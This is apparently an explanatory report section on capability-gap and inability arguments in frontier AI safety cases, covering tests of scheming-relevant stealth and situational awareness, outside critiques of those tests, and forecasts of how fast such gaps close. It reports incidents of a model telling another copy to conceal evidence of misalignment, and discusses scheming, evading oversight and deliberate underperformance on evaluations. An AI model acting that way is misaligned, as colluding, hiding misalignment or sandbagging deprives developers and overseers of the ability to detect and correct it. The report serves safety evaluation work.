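A developer should test the gap separately for each kind of user covered by its thresholds. A test of the model alone may be enough to show that a novice could not use it for a given attack, but not that an expert couldn't.

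A capability gap probably protects most against a model that acts against its developer, because the model has no human accomplice. Other models may still help it. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

### Arguments from inability

Developers can use a gap to argue for release by making an inability argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. As *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it, the developer claims that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer divides this claim into red lines and provides evidence that the model has not crossed them.

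Google uses a model's lack of certain capabilities as a criterion for release. It defines each critical capability level as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs for a particular route to severe harm. If a model is below all of these levels, Google considers the risk acceptable because the model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to such harm.

To rule out a whole class of harms, an inability argument only has to show that the model lacks one ability essential to them. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, apply this idea to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal that its developers don't share. They argue that scheming can cause severe harm only if the model has both the stealth to avoid the kind of oversight that companies use for human employees and the situational awareness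 to understand its own circumstances and use that knowledge.

The developer then has to show only that the model lacks either stealth or situational awareness. The researchers built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. They consider the argument valid if the model passes fewer than four stealth tests or fewer than nine awareness tests. The models they tested passed two stealth tests and three awareness tests. The researchers admit that the exact cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

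Requiring two abilities makes the argument stronger, but perhaps by less than it seems. Suppose the tests leave a 20% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 20% chance that it has enough awareness. If these are independent, the chance that it has both is 4%. But if the same poor elicitation hid both abilities, the chance could be close to 20%. The argument also assumes that severe harm requires both abilities. If there is a 10% chance that the model could cause severe harm without either, the argument can't support more than 90% confidence, however good the tests are.

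Outside reviewers have challenged that premise. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point to disasters that required no stealth, each of which began with a single change that passed the ordinary controls. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

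The CrowdStrike case is a good objection, because a misaligned model with the same access might need to escape notice only once. Knight Capital's loss is less convincing, since it is below the $1 billion that the reviewers use to define severe harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists a similar objection to the other half of the premise: a misaligned AI without situational awareness could still cause harm.

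Barrett and colleagues also question how much the failed tests prove. They find moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on these particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. The tests don't rule out deliberate underperformance. The paper also leaves unclear whether the argument covers the model with tools and lasting memory, or a human who misuses the model while it schemes and who could supply some of the stealth it lacks.

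The results are also from older models, released in 2024 and 2025, and Phuong and colleagues tailored their prompts only to the Gemini models. METR has since observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning often mentions the possibility of a test. These observations don't show that either model would pass the eleven awareness tests, but they make the situational awareness half of the argument less dependable for recent models, so a developer might have to rely on the stealth half alone.

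Google's framework now includes a separate level for stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches it can still be acceptable if Google's safeguards are good enough, or if Google judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

### How long a gap lasts

A real gap at release can close within a few months. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It considered the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. By June 2026, the strictest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about four times as long, although the two ranges overlap slightly.

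If progress follows a steady trend, an assessor can estimate how long a gap in task length will last:

$$\text{months} = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{required horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the number of months the horizon takes to double. Suppose a dangerous task requires a horizon of 32 hours and the model's horizon is 8 hours. The gap is then two doublings. If each doubling takes 4.7 months, the gap lasts a little over nine months. But AISI found that the trend for recent models was about 60% steeper when it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. At that faster pace, the gap would last about six months.

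The formula works only for gaps that close gradually, but a newer version of Mythos Preview closed its gap on the simulated industrial attack within about a month. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, so a developer has to test a new model on the previous model's strengths as well as its weaknesses.

Google sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to allow for progress. They are meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is faster than expected, Google may lower the thresholds or test more often.

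The developer may itself be closing the gap in stealth and situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a model more useful to customers. They recommend that a safety case based on inability state in advance what behaviour would invalidate it.
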